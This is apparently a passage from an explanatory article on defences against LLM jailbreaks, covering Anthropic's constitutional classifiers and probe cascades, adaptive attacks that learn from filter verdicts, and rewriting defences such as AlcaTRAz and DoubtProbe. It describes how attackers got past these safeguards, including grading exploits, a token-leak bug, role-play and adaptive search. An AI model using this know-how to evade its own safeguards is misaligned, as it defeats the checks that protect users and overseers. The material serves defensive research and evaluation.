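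Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others produced very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

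Anthropic also measured each layer on a sample of the participants' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the aligned model. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, which probably explains the low starting rates.

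The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for deployment. Anthropic then trained a less restrictive version on a chemical-weapons constitution. In an automated test with disguises absent from its training data, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. It refused 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this later version, which people quoting the paper can easily miss.

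### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier for both query and answer, after testing found ways past the old design. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair, so Anthropic looked for ways to avoid running it on everything.

The solution was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 1/3. With roughly 10% of traffic going on to the large classifier, the average cost is

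1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which scores activations as NeuroFilter does but keeps checking while the model writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was.

For exchanges it passes on to the large classifier, the system combines that classifier's score with the probe's. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the combination beat either score alone. It also beat a pair of external classifiers, whose scores were more strongly correlated with each other than the probe's and large classifier's were. In the TAP example, by contrast, the two checks mostly missed the same attacks.

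Anthropic ran paid attack programmes against four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
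| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is also less certain because the four systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between programmes.

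The paper compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The 0.073% in the table is a closer comparison, because it comes from a later implementation of the same two-classifier design. The production system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate systems, though 0.05% is only one query in 2,000.

In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no participant found a universal jailbreak, one that got the production system to answer all eight questions. Participants had found none on the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So even when a paid programme finds no universal jailbreak, one may still exist.

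### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows about a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Xin and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale by rerunning TAP on Mistral 7B, this time letting the attack use the moderation service's verdict.

| Test | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6 |
| Filter, standard attack | 28.4 |
| Filter, adaptive attack | 88.3 |

The filter stopped about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the attacker ignored it, and about 10% when the attacker adapted to it. Xin and colleagues stress that adapting took more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is a small obstacle for an automated attacker. The experiment covered one attack, one model and one filter, but McKenzie and colleagues also found that attacks adapted to a pipeline did far better than standard ones.

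A fixed test measures one attack, while an adaptive attacker can choose the best of many. Suppose users know 20 rewordings that make the library's assistant reveal an ending, and the library adds a filter that blocks 18 of them. A tester who picks one rewording at random will measure a success rate of 10%. A user who keeps trying will find one of the other two and succeed every time. The success rate of any fixed attack is therefore only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

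Fixed tests also favour the defence because they often use prompts that were selected or tuned to work on an unprotected model. Almost any change to the pipeline can disrupt such a prompt, even if the change would not hinder an attacker who can write a new one.

Deployers should therefore test the whole pipeline with people who know how it works, as Anthropic did when it described its architecture to participants. They should also choose layers that tend to fail on different inputs. Refusals should look the same and take the same time whichever layer caused them, since any difference helps an attacker work out what to change. This is hard to do when users see the answer as the model writes it, because an answer that stops halfway reveals that an output filter flagged it.

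Several blocked attempts from one account are evidence of an attack, and a deployer can slow down or suspend the account. To stop an attack that needs only three or four rounds, the deployer would have to act after very few blocked attempts. If the filter often blocks harmless queries, innocent users would then be suspended too.

### Voting over rewritten queries

Rewriting defences try to break the attack without deciding whether a query is harmful. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, proposed an early version that works as follows:

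1. A language model rewrites several copies of the query, for example by summarising, translating or correcting the spelling.
2. The protected model answers each copy.
3. A judge marks each response as an answer or a refusal, and the majority wins.
4. The system returns a randomly chosen response from the winning side.

For example, a user might tell the library's assistant to play a critic who loves spoilers and then ask for the ending. A summary of that prompt may drop the role and keep the question, which the assistant refuses to answer.

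Voting helps only if the rewriting has already weakened the attack enough. Suppose the model receives five rewritten copies of a harmful query and has the same independent chance of answering each one. If that chance is 30%, the model answers at least three copies about 16% of the time, so voting roughly halves the attacker's chance. If it is 60%, voting raises the attacker's chance to about 68%. The same effect protects harmless queries, because if the model has a 95% chance of answering each copy, the majority vote favours an answer more than 99.8% of the time.

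Rewriting can damage a harmless request. In an example from Ji and colleagues' paper, changing the verbs to the past tense turned an instruction to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review". They therefore trained a small network to choose suitable rewrites for each query, rewarding it when the language model refused attacks and answered harmless questions correctly. They reported a good balance between safety and usefulness on three models, including against adaptive attacks. But they tested only three kinds of attack, all from 2023, and their method calls the language model several times for every query.

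### Inserting punctuation with a learned rule

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) describe a newer defence that rewrites the query only once, inserting punctuation marks at chosen points. They expect this to disrupt the precise wording that many jailbreaks depend on while leaving ordinary questions readable.

Genetic programming, a search method that imitates evolution, produced the rule. The search started with 50 random rules, tested them on 230 attack prompts, and combined and altered the best ones over 105 generations. Rules scored higher for reducing harmful answers and adding little text, but not directly for giving good answers to harmless questions.

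The researchers tested the winning rule on 33 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, using 22 attacks and plain harmful requests. A language model scored each response from 0 for no help to 10 for full compliance. The average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of responses scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. On 1,120 harmless questions, where a high score is good, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

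More than a quarter of the attacks still produced a seriously harmful answer. The defence also did poorly against a random-search attack, whose median score was still 8 after the rewriting. Occasionally the punctuation led a model to answer a request that it would have refused in its original form.

Reš and colleagues compared their method, AlcaTRAz, with three other defences by adding the reduction in the harmful score to the change in the harmless one. AlcaTRAz gets 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90. Llama Guard gets 5.35 − 7.52 = −2.17, because it blocked so many harmless questions that its average score on them was only 1.10. By contrast, in Xin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard flagged only 6% of harmless prompts, even though they were meant to be difficult. If it had lost only 6% of the harmless score in the first comparison and kept its effect on attacks, its total would have been about 4.8, far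 ahead of AlcaTRAz. That estimate is too generous, since a filter that passes more harmless questions would probably pass more attacks too. Still, the comparison depends heavily on how Reš and colleagues set up Llama Guard, and they warn against generalising from that result.

Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers who are unaware of the defence, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know the exact rule. They test only the unaware ones. The rule treats a given query the same way every time, so an attacker who knows it can work out what text the model will receive. They claim no robustness against such an attacker, and note that adaptive attacks have mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that also alters characters.

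### Rewriting as a test

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the query only to check it, and the model still receives the original. DoubtProbe is therefore an input filter, although its check relies heavily on rewriting.

One filter uses a language model to break the query into a structured outline. A second model call reconstructs the query from the outline alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. For example, a user might scatter a question about a novel's ending among the pieces of a word puzzle. The outline may record only that the user wants a puzzle solved. The reconstruction would then leave out the question about the ending, and the filter would block the query because the two versions don't match. The filter also checks the original query for harmful intent, and either check can block it.

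The paper proves that if two different queries produce the same outline, no reconstruction can be faithful to both. This explains how information can be lost, but only experiments can show whether jailbreaks lose more than complicated harmless requests do.

Yin and colleagues used nine sets of attack prompts against Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. They also tested each check alone.

| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Reconstruction only | Intent check only | Both |
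|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scripts | 42.8 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| Prompts revised by a second model | 45.1 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Code-like prompts | 15.2 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Average of all nine sets | 23.7 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The two checks help against different attacks. Reconstruction works well against code-like prompts but does almost nothing against role-play, because the text stays coherent and little goes missing.

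The reported role-play figure with both checks, 24.9%, is lower than the blocking rule allows. Reconstruction alone removed 0.5 points and the intent check alone removed 10.2, so together they should remove at most 10.7 points and leave at least 32.1%. The gap suggests that the runs also differed in some other way, perhaps through random variation in the verdicts or answers.

DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. In the same tests, Llama Guard 2 refused an average of 59% across the two sets, Llama Guard 3 refused 81%, and Llama Guard 4 refused about 5%. Xin and colleagues reported 6% for the original Llama Guard. Because these rates differ so much, it is unsafe to quote an over-refusal rate for "Llama Guard" without the version and settings.

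In a test of just five harmless and five harmful prompts, the defence added only 5% to the response time because its checks run while the model is writing. The system holds back the answer until the checks finish. The defence also requires more computation, since each query needs several extra calls to a large language model.

Unlike Reš and colleagues, Yin and colleagues also tested attacks that could revise their prompts while attacking the defended system. Three automated attacks succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. The 22% came from an evolutionary search, although DoubtProbe had reduced the success rate of every fixed set of search-based prompts to 0%. All three attacks were general-purpose and predate DoubtProbe, so an attack designed around its reconstruction step might succeed more often.
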